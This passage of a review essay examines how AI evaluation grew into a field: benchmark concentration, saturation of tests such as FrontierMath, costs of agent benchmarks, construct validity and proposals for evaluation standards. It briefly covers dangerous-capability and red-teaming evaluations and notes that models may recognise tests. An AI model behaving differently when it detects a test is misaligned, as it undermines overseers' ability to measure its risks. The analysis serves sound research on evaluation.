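The number of new tests doesn't show how many are used. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) tried to find out which ones get attention. They took a public registry of 248 benchmarks as it stood in June 2025, of which 134 met their requirements for open papers, code and data. For comparison, they used a Stanford list of 418 models. They then built a network linking each benchmark to its authors and each author to an institution, using a language model to infer the institution from the paper's title and year.

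Each benchmark received an "authority" score based on its citations and on its stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like:

authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

The institutions behind a benchmark split its score equally. With natural logarithms, a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 1,000 stars scores 8.6, less than three times the 3.0 scored by a benchmark with 10 of each. An institution can therefore rank highly by producing many benchmarks, even if few of them are famous.

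Cebrian and colleagues found that benchmarks and their authors had multiplied while influence remained concentrated. The number of people writing benchmark papers each year rose from about 40 in 2016 to more than 600 in 2022. BIG-bench, which had hundreds of contributors, probably accounts for much of that peak. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the benchmarks. Of 424 institutions, the top one held about 31% of all authority and the top three held nearly half. The largest producer of models had made about 17% of them, so Cebrian and colleagues conclude that influence over evaluation is more concentrated than model development.

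That conclusion is doubtful, because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It also reports a standard index of concentration, the sum of every institution's squared share, as 0.042. If one institution held 31%, its share alone would add 0.31², or 0.096. With an index of 0.042, the largest share can be at most 20.5%, which is not far from the 17% for models. The figures for the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one party has everything, are also inconsistent. The text gives 0.89 for authority, but a table of robustness checks starts from 0.675, and 0.889 appears elsewhere as the figure for countries.

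Attention to benchmarks is still very uneven by either set of numbers. Age explains some of this, since older benchmarks have had longer to collect citations, but adjusting for age lowered the Gini coefficient by only 4% to 14%. It is not clear that the inequality is shrinking as more benchmarks appear, because the estimated decline in concentration, about 14% a year, has a margin of error that includes no change. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a steady supply of new benchmarks did the most to keep a few from dominating, while making evaluators avoid overused tests had little effect.

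### From making benchmarks to studying them

Most of the growth so far has been in new datasets. In the 2025 NeurIPS track, 84% of accepted papers introduced a new dataset as part of a benchmark or evaluation, according to NeurIPS. For 2026, the conference renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and widened its scope. NeurIPS now defines evaluation as any method or resource that researchers use to support a judgement about an AI system, which includes user studies, audits, simulators and red teaming as well as benchmarks.

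The track's call for papers now explicitly invites work that shows why a benchmark fails, repeats someone else's evaluation or reports a negative result. These papers don't need to introduce a model or beat an earlier score. Critiques were not entirely new to the track, which published Raji and colleagues' criticism of general benchmarks in its first year.

The rules for datasets became tighter. In its call for papers, NeurIPS asks authors to explain what claims a dataset can support, under what assumptions and with what limits. A large dataset with no stated use is unlikely to be accepted. Reviewers also no longer see authors' names by default.

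Replication studies gained a second venue at the same time. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), which has invited researchers to repeat published work since 2018, became an official NeurIPS track and accepted 16 papers. The challenge covers all of machine learning, so some of these papers may not be about evaluation, and even 16 would be very few compared with the thousands of new tests.

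### Textbooks, courses and jobs

Teaching material on AI evaluation has also begun to appear. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* is the first chapter of a textbook on the subject, with learning outcomes and a timed plan for a lecture of 75 to 90 minutes. It borrows heavily from educational and psychological testing. One of its examples is a coding benchmark whose scores are reliable, meaning they barely change from one run to the next. But the scores measure memory instead of coding ability, because the questions come from a tutorial site that the best models were trained on.

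A textbook suggests that its writers see enough common material to teach, which was hardly true when evaluation was one step in building a classifier, but one textbook is limited evidence of growth. Published workshop totals are no better. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, after a significant rise in submissions, but those figures cover every subject at the conference. Nobody seems to have counted evaluation courses or job titles from year to year.

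## Why did the field expand?

Two explanations fit the timing best. General-purpose models gave evaluators far more to test, and from late 2022 almost anyone could test one. Demand for new tests then continued because models kept reaching near-maximum scores on existing ones. Fear of severe harm, competition between developers and new laws explain particular parts of the field better than its overall growth. Most of the evidence for this is the order of events, because nobody seems to have surveyed evaluators about why they took up the work.

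| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The best model passes the human estimate on GLUE |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, and MMLU appears |
| 2021 | NeurIPS opens its Datasets and Benchmarks Track |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | Researchers set out the case for dangerous-capability evaluations |
| November 2023 | Britain sets up its AI safety institute |
| 2024 | The European Union adopts its AI Act |

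The NeurIPS track is older than ChatGPT, the safety institutes and the AI laws, so none of those three can explain how the expansion began. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but that draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The track also doesn't prove that general-purpose models started the expansion. It covered all of machine learning, and people who built image or speech datasets also wanted somewhere to publish.

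### More to test, and more people able to test it

The field may have grown because general-purpose models do many jobs, and each job needs its own test. A model that only sorts reviews needs one test, while a model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions needs at least three, and probably more if people use it in several languages. If so, new tests should have spread into new subjects, and Wang's count of papers that introduce or update tests shows that they did.

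Generality alone doesn't explain the growth, because GPT-3 was already general in 2020 and Wang's count didn't rise sharply until 2023. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT, which let anyone use a model like GPT-3 through a chat window.

Burden and colleagues argue that the field drew in evaluators from psychology, economics, the social sciences and safety engineering because using the best models now takes less technical expertise. In 2019, a psychologist testing a language model on a reasoning puzzle usually had to collect examples, train the model on them and write code to score it. By 2023, they could type the puzzle into a chat window or, with a little programming skill, send a thousand puzzles through a developer's API overnight.

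The evidence for this influx from other fields is indirect, because Burden and colleagues don't count evaluators by discipline. Most of the model comparisons that *When Technology Outruns Science* collected appeared in journals. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, so many of these evaluators probably came from other fields.

Making a new test also became cheap compared with training a model. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge scientific ideas, reports a total development cost of $11,364. That figure appears in an account of model usage fees, so it probably leaves out the researchers' time. Many university groups could afford that sum, though few have the money to train a leading model.

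Other developments in early 2023 could also have drawn people into evaluation. OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta released a model that researchers could run on their own machines, and AI received enormous publicity.

### Tests wear out

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 because older tests no longer separated the best models. Leading models initially solved fewer than 2% of its problems, but they improved so quickly that Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdocs wrote most of its 50 problems, each spending weeks on a small piece of research and condensing the result into a question that a computer could mark. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Epoch AI thought some of the problems might resist AI for decades,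 but models solved them within 14 months.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original | Epoch AI |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 88% | corrected | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected | OpenAI |

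Epoch AI has made two of the corrected set's 43 problems public, and a model that solved 40 of the other 41 would score 97.6%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated because every problem had by then been solved at least once by some model.

The first and last scores in the table come from different versions of the test. After OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, Epoch AI audited the test, using two language models to flag suspect problems and mathematicians to check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the new version, although their ranking hardly changed.

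The corrections can explain only part of the rise. If no model could have scored on any of those 19 problems, the highest possible score on the original 50 was 62%. On the sound problems alone, scores would then have risen from about 8% at launch to about 61% for GPT-5.4 Pro, rather than from 5% to 38%. GPT-5.4 Pro was therefore perhaps much closer to saturating the test than its original score suggested.

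Who runs the test also matters. OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath have differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons: a more powerful scaffold, more computing per problem, or a different selection of problems. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, has 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original set, along with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped its earlier models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, though with so few problems the difference is not statistically significant.

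Humanity's Last Exam has a similar history. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI built it because models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Its 2,500 questions cover more than 100 subjects. In early 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 scored 8%, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

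Fable 5.2 had tools and the early models did not, so tools account for some of the rise. The questions are supposed to be hard to answer with a quick web search, but a model that can run code and read several papers still has an advantage. The exam isn't saturated yet, but Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a new edition from September 2026 that replaces some easy questions with harder ones. It is meant for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which mistakes in the answer key matter more than ability.

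Public rankings show the same turnover. The Artificial Analysis index was at version 5.0.1 in November 2026, and at least six of its nine tests were revised or harder editions of earlier ones. The index used Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working at a command line, while *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (March 2026) had studied version 2.0.

Saturation clearly forces evaluators to replace tests, but it is much less clear that it made the field bigger. If evaluators want *K* usable tests at any time and each lasts *L* years, they need *K*/*L* new ones a year. Wang's count of papers rose 33-fold between 2022 and 2025. For saturation alone to explain that, tests would have to saturate 33 times faster. But GLUE was useful for little more than a year in 2018 and 2019, Tier 4 lasted about as long, and Humanity's Last Exam has already lasted longer. These are only three famous tests,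 but they show no such fall in *L*, so most of the growth must have come from *K*, because people wanted to test more things, or from tests that nobody needed.

### Fear of severe harm

The founding statement on dangerous-capability evaluations is *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 by Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits. The paper argued that developers need dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could do extreme harm, and what it called alignment evaluations to find out whether the model is inclined to. It listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring weapons and spreading copies of itself. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and how tightly to secure it.

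This created demand for tests that look for the worst a system might do, whereas a benchmark usually reports an average. Burden and colleagues place these tests in a tradition they call "Evals". Finding the worst case takes red teaming, because a representative set of questions is only enough to measure an average.

Fear of severe harm explains little of the growth in papers. The number of new tests was already rising quickly when Shevlane and colleagues published their paper. Cybersecurity, the category in Wang's data closest to severe harm, accounted for about 8% of the increase between early 2024 and early 2026, and some of those tests were probably about defence or ordinary security work. But a count of papers is a poor measure of evaluation for severe harm, because developers and governments keep many of the tests secret. Its influence is easier to see in developers' own reports, such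 as Anthropic's, where only a small part covers useful capabilities.

### Competition and law

Developers want tests on which they can show a lead. OpenAI opened its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, with benchmark results, including 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model. Both are informative, but only the higher one is good for advertising. The model got 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests.

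Competition can expand the field in two ways. When every rival scores 98% on a test, developers look for a harder one because the scores are no use for advertising. They also pay for tests, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, though it may have wanted a good measure of its own progress as much as publicity. But competition alone may not explain the expansion, because it began much earlier, as Baidu's cheating on ImageNet shows. Growing financial stakes could explain why its effect became stronger, but no study here separates their influence from that of better models.

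Legal requirements came even later. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU AI Act as the first government mandate to evaluate general-purpose models. But Wang's count had already risen more than fivefold in the year before the EU adopted the act. Some researchers may have anticipated the act, but it is unlikely that many wrote benchmarks in 2023 to prepare for duties that did not yet apply.

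The growth of AI evaluation may also have helped bring about regulation. The EU AI Act refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for judging a model's capabilities, and lawmakers would hardly have written this unless they believed that such tools existed or soon would. Law and public money better explain what came afterwards, such as government testing teams and steady work for people who can test models against a legal standard.

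### What holds the field back

Tests of agents have become expensive, even though the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of benchmarking models had risen overall. The average cost of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, stayed about the same, but for some models a single run cost thousands of dollars. A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research skills, costs about $300 in fees and $360 in computing, much less than the most demanding tests.

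| Test | Approximate cost of one run for one model |
|---|---|
| ResearchGym | $660 |
| Artificial Analysis index (Claude Fable 5.2) | at least $15,500 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-6 Astra) | $19,000 or $26,000, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Erdős (GPT-6 Astra) | $20,000 |

For comparison, Liang and colleagues tested all the commercial models in HELM in 2022 for about the cost of two FrontierMath Erdős runs.

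Agents are expensive partly because the software usually sends the model everything that has happened so far at each step. If every step adds *k* tokens, the model reads about *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. An agent that takes 30 steps instead of 15 therefore reads almost four times as much. *Proof of Time* found this pattern in practice, with token use often growing faster than the number of messages its agents could send.

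Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens during the Artificial Analysis tests and generated 275 million output tokens. At list prices, the output cost $11,000. The input would have cost about $226,000 at the full rate, or about $4,500 if every token had qualified for the 98% discount on recently processed text. The actual input cost must have been between those two figures, so the $15,500 total in the table is a minimum.

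Repetition multiplies these costs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and each agent attempts every task five times, for a total of 445 attempts. *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a team building an agent tests it again after every change to the prompt, the software or the model. At a few hundred dollars per test, dozens of tests cost more than many practitioners can spend.

Good test questions are also getting harder to obtain. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes and drew on nearly 1,000 experts, according to Epoch AI. The prizes come to $200 a question, not counting the cost of checking the answers. If each of the 50 original problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 took three weeks to write, the set took nearly three years of mathematicians' time, yet 19 of the problems had to be corrected or removed within a year.

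Mathematicians have begun to test models on questions that nobody has answered, which avoids the cost of inventing new ones. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so no expert has to mark the answers. Contamination isn't a concern until someone publishes a solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the first official run and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

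Formal proofs can also be expensive to write. One earlier AI result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines as a formal proof in Lean, so a model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before it finishes formalizing it. The alternative is to pay people to read the proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a rival project, First Proof, that needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions. First Proof would need referees again for every new system.

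Testers can save money if they need only a decision, not a precise score. *EarlyEval* predicts partway through an attempt whether an agent will succeed, then stops the attempt. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses successive halving, which tries all the candidates on a few tasks, drops the weaker ones and spends the remaining budget on the candidates that are left. On SWE-bench, this method met the study's target for choosing a good agent at 6.6% of the cost of testing every candidate on every task.

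The same study suggests that some expensive testing yields little information. It looked at agents that no rival beat on both cost and accuracy, and compared each with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 cases, the data were insufficient to establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

So far, cost seems to have affected who does the testing more than how much testing gets done. *The Price of Progress* argues that independent academic benchmarking has become prohibitively expensive, and that this has helped private firms like Artificial Analysis to grow. The expense may well be prohibitive for a small university group that wants to run the newest agents on the longest tasks, but not for the field as a whole, because Wang's count was still growing quickly in 2026.

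### How far the causes can be separated

The best-supported explanation is that the field grew because models became general and then became easy to access. Generality explains why tests spread into so many subjects, and access explains why the number of tests rose sharply after ChatGPT and not after GPT-3. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because the effect of access depended on generality. Few psychologists or doctors would have been drawn to a chatbot that could only sort reviews.

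The effects of saturation and competition are also hard to separate. Developers compete on public tests, which is one reason the tests saturate, and when a test saturates, developers look for another. Dates don't help separate the two effects, because both saturation and competition were present before 2020. A yearly count of evaluators by discipline and by who paid them would help separate the causes in both cases.

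## Is AI evaluation one discipline yet?

AI evaluation is not yet one discipline. A discipline needs shared concepts, accepted methods, training for newcomers, standards, and a way to settle disputes. Evaluators have a start on all of these, but they often use the same word for different things, and few people follow the many proposed standards. Evaluators can sometimes settle a dispute about how someone calculated a score, but they have no agreed way to settle one about what the score means.

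### Six traditions

In the broadest survey of the field, Burden and colleagues labelled more than 125 papers by their goals, methods and culture, and sorted them into six traditions. For goals, they recorded which property the evaluators cared about, such as performance, safety or cost, and whether they reported an average or an extreme. For methods, they recorded where the tasks came from, whether the test changed in response to the system's answers, and how the evaluators judged those answers. For culture, they recorded who did the evaluating, why, and which discipline they came from.

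| Tradition | Papers | What the evaluators want to know | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | Which system does best under the same conditions? | ImageNet |
| Exploratory | 18 | Is a particular hunch about a model's behaviour right? | Testing whether models trained on "A is B" learn that "B is A" |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | How much of some underlying ability does a model have? | Estimating ability in eighth-grade mathematics with methods from psychological testing |
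| Safety evals | 13 | What is the worst the system might do? | Red teaming a language model |
| Formal test and verification | 10 | Can anyone guarantee that the system stays within set limits? | Safety assurance for self-driving cars |
| Real-world impact | 4 | What changes when people use the system? | Asking people how helpful they found a chatbot for mathematics |

The counts add up to more than the number of papers because a few papers belong to two traditions. The counts are also poor estimates of each tradition's share of the field, because Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety, favoured the previous five years and kept some older classics. They suspect that benchmarking is overrepresented because of the recent focus on language models. But choosing for variety would have lowered benchmarking's share, so it is hard to say whether its count is too high or too low. Assigning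 a paper to a tradition also takes judgement, and the team presents the six traditions as its own attempt to map the field.

One discipline can contain several traditions. Medical researchers run laboratory experiments, clinical trials and population surveys, and they can mostly use one another's results. AI evaluators do this less. According to Burden and colleagues, developers of leading models often combine benchmarks with safety evals, but other combinations are uncommon, and researchers in one tradition tend to overlook work in the others.

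Regulators and companies also use the term "capability evaluation" for different things. A regulator who asks for one wants to know whether a system is safe to release, while a company thinking of buying the system wants to know whether it can take over particular tasks. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts. A security firm that wants to automate its own testing would probably find the model too unreliable to buy. A regulator would notice that an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The firm and the regulator can both be right, but only if each knows which question the test was meant to answer.

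A few researchers have tried to make the field's vocabulary more consistent. Carro and colleagues organise terms that evaluators already use instead of inventing new ones, hoping that more people will accept their framework. It covers only capability evaluations and leaves out real-world impact. Inconsistencies remain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 proposal for borrowing the methods of clinical trials, says that leading AI organisations' definitions contradict one another.

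### What an error bar leaves out

Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly on a reasoning test, an example score from the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook. Its score of 86% has a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 / 500), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on questions of the same kind is about 83% to 89%. With 50,000 questions, the standard error would be below 0.2 points.

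A small error bar does not show that a benchmark's questions measure reasoning. They might all be arithmetic word problems, or the model might have seen many of the answers in training. In either case, adding similar questions would shrink the error bar without making the benchmark a better measure of reasoning. This is the problem of construct validity, which Raji and colleagues raised about ImageNet and GLUE.

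AIMS Lab adopts a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom. A test is valid for an ability if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Nobody can read this off the scores themselves, so evaluators have to collect evidence from several directions:

- Experts can check what the 500 questions cover. A test with only arithmetic leaves out logical and causal reasoning.
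- Researchers can compare many models' scores with their scores on other tests. The scores should track other reasoning tests closely and tests of memorisation less closely.
- Testers can rewrite the questions with new names and numbers. If the score fell from 86% to 60%, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and memorised answers a likely one.
- Researchers can check whether the score predicts anything outside the test, such as how useful the model is to people doing work that requires reasoning.

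If models that do well on one kind of reasoning problem also do well on another, they may have one general reasoning ability or two separate abilities that tend to improve together. AIMS Lab shows that both theories can predict exactly the same correlations, so correlations alone can leave the question open. To find out, a developer would have to change something, for example by training a model on one kind of problem and testing whether it improves on the other.

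### What 445 benchmark papers did

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers supply this kind of evidence. The study began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language technology. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a standard set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on it.

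| What the reviewers found | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Took at least some questions from whatever data were easy to get | 39.3% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions that papers did give to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested case, since people disagree about what counts as harm. Red teaming seems to have the same weakness. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) argues that red teams can rely on undocumented or arbitrary definitions of what they are testing, which makes their findings hard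 to verify later.

The lack of statistics is the easiest failure to fix. If one model scores 86% on 500 questions and another scores 84%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points when each model gets its own random set of questions, so the two-point lead could easily be luck. Giving both models the same questions usually allows a more precise comparison, but it still requires a calculation that most of these papers leave out.

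Convenient data can cause less obvious problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so the examiners picked numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those questions therefore wouldn't predict how well it does with large numbers, on which language models have done worse.

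The 53.4% figure for construct validity probably overstates the share of benchmarks that are valid, because reviewers counted any evidence that a paper presented, including its authors' suggestion that their design better captured what users want.

All of these rates are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Questions like whether a definition is contested leave a lot of room for opinion. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops in 2024, while about three-quarters of the papers in Wang's count of new tests appeared in 2025 or 2026. Practice may have improved since, but nobody seems to have repeated the review.

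Bean and colleagues wrote a checklist of eight recommendations and tried it on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The benchmark does well on several of them. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch, clearly described the kind of problems they were, and reported results over multiple runs. But they did not keep a hidden set of questions, and models later did noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They also published no analysis of models' errors.

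The verdict is that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that people should be more careful about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. A well-made benchmark can still mislead its readers, because 500 questions that are good evidence for a modest claim can be weak evidence for a more ambitious one.

### Calls for a science of evaluation

Several groups have argued that evaluators should learn from older fields, but they disagree about which ones. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* (2024) uses aviation as its example. In the early twentieth century, pilots and engineers were mostly trying to get planes to fly reliably and had few agreed practices. Between about 1920 and 1950 they settled on basic norms, helped by an American law of 1926 and the founding of an international aviation body in 1944. After about 1960, regulators enforced detailed standards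 based on statistical analysis. Apollo Research thought that dangerous-capability evaluation was still at the first of these stages. As evidence, it cited a finding that small changes in a prompt's formatting could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Apollo Research suggests that in a mature field, an evaluator could state that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use. To claim this with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need about 30,000 independent trials without a bad outcome. The trials would also have to resemble normal use, which is difficult to arrange with models that recognise tests.

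Commenters on the post questioned the comparison with aviation. An aviation engineer usually wants to establish a minimum, for example that a plane can safely fly at least a certain distance. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities wants to establish a maximum, which requires showing that nobody could get the model to do a certain thing with any prompt or tool. Failed attempts alone can't show this. The objection is a good one for dangerous-capability tests, but it matters less for reliability tests, where evaluators, like aircraft engineers, want to show that failures are rare.

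Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of industries in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. For them, a science has testable theories and instruments whose results are consistent and hold outside the laboratory, and its researchers keep improving both. Building a benchmark that people expect to be obsolete within months doesn't fit this description well. They draw three lessons from the history of safety testing.

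One is to measure what happens in the real world, both before and after release. Reports from doctors and patients helped American health authorities discover that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause heart inflammation, which led to a warning and adjusted dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI evaluators had done little of this. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

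They also recommend revising what evaluators measure. Car makers and regulators first blamed drivers for accidents, then began to judge how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. AI evaluators might similarly begin by testing whether a model writes code that runs. If monitoring then shows that users often misunderstand working code and misapply it, evaluators can add a test of how readable the code is.

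The last lesson is to build institutions. The United States set up a federal road-safety agency after a 1966 law, and the agency's tests led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tires. Weidinger and colleagues cite an estimate that vehicle safety efforts saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of testing from the effects of seat belts, better design and the power to order recalls, so it is better evidence for a whole system of regulation than for testing alone.

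These industries mostly test products with a known purpose, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge. A drug, for example, is meant to treat a particular illness, even if doctors sometimes prescribe it for others. General-purpose models have no such purpose to test against. They can also produce different outputs from the same input, and long conversations add risks that develop over time.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think the closest relatives are the social sciences, whose researchers have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract things that people disagree about, such as ideology and democracy. They recommend separating four levels, which they illustrate with a test of whether a chatbot demeans social groups:

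1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by "demeaning".
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition. The evaluators choose particular groups and list language patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease.
3. The instruments are the guidelines, human annotators or software that count those patterns.
4. The measurements are the counts that come out.

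A critic can then object to the definition without understanding the software. Someone with a disability might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", an omission that came up in the team's own work. Fixing that would require a better definition. An engineer might instead find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, which would require correcting the program.

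Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a vague concept to a measuring instrument. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes relied on online workers to apply a loose definition, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The same habit could explain some of the contested definitions that Bean and colleagues found. The framework makes it easier to see what people disagree about, though it won't make them agree, and political scientists still argue about how to measure democracy. Clarifying the disagreements seems a reasonable first step for a field in which researchers use "reasoning" to mean many different things.

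### Standards, training and disputes

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found 52 papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed ways to carry out or report evaluations, and extracted 730 recommendations from them. They then built a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models to see what evaluators report in practice.

In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. Records of agent tests always lacked at least one. These figures describe only what reached the database, so some settings may have been available elsewhere, for instance in a developer's long report, where they would be hard to find.

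This makes disputes hard to notice, let alone settle. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure, 94 differed by more than 5%. This suggests that independent repetition often turns up a disagreement. It doesn't show that half of all published scores are wrong, because these cases are few and probably unusual, and the 5% threshold ignores random variation.

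Evaluators can resolve some disagreements by checking how each side ran the test. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes how researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed conflicting MMLU scores for the same LLaMA model. After a long investigation, they traced the difference to the software that ran the test. There is no similar check when people accept a score of 86% but disagree about whether it shows reasoning.

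Formal standards are at an early stage. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, covers benchmarks of general-purpose AI (GPAI) and studies of how much a model helps people do something. Its suggestions address the design, implementation, execution and documentation of an evaluation, and aim to make the result internally valid, applicable elsewhere and reproducible. RAND drew on statistics, psychology, economics and biology as well as machine learning and, as the title suggests, did not present the list as settled. Governments have also begun to share testing guidance, but the document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results.

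Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that policy documents refer to evaluations as if they were already standards, which normally come from expertise, deliberation and consensus. The companies that sell AI help design many of these evaluations. A law that calls for "appropriate" evaluation may therefore rely on an agreement that evaluators haven't yet reached.

Training for evaluators is also new. AIMS Lab's textbook gives students a common starting point, and NeurIPS's renamed track gives them somewhere to publish work on evaluation itself. There doesn't yet seem to be a qualification that most employers expect of evaluators. An evaluator from psychology and one from computer security may have little training in common, which probably helps explain why the six traditions have stayed apart.

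### Should evaluators wait for better tests or stricter rules?

People have to make decisions about AI before the field matures. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* accepts most of the criticisms above but argues that ignoring evaluations is as serious a mistake as trusting them too much. Policymakers who reject imperfect tests usually fall back on impressions. Even a bad evaluation gives some information to a reader who understands how it was done.

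Even a poor test can be useful, mainly when a model fails it. Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that a test passes 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. A model that passes has a 54% chance of being safe, barely above the 50% chance it had before the test, while a model that fails has only a 20% chance. The test would do harm if a regulator treated a pass as proof of safety, or if a developer trained its models to pass without making them safer. The argument for imperfect tests therefore depends on people knowing roughly how imperfect the tests are, and published results often leave out the details needed to work that out.

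Setting strict standards too soon could also lock in outdated tests. If regulators had standardised evaluation practice in 2022, they might have required a plain prompt with five examples and a single answer. Within a few years, they would have learned little from this test about agents that use tools and work for hours. Developers would have had to keep running it, and some might have treated compliance as a substitute for looking for new dangers. In a RAND working paper, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed a European taskforce that would promote good evaluation practice "adaptably" as conditions change, which is one way to reduce this risk.

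Manheim wants evaluators to adopt better shared practices now and does not think standards would be premature, pointing to existing checklists and to a standard for language-model evaluation that the International Organization for Standardization is developing. But Manheim observes that evaluations are changing faster than the frameworks for using them. A single standard would also not suit everyone, because auditors may need to keep secret the questions that the public would want to see.

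The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some rules go out of date much faster than others. A rule that names a benchmark or a prompt may last a year or two. But it would have made sense in the speech contests of 1987 to require evaluators to state what they were trying to measure, which model version and settings they tested, and how uncertain their results were, and it still makes sense for tests of agents.

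## How do AI developers use evaluation results?

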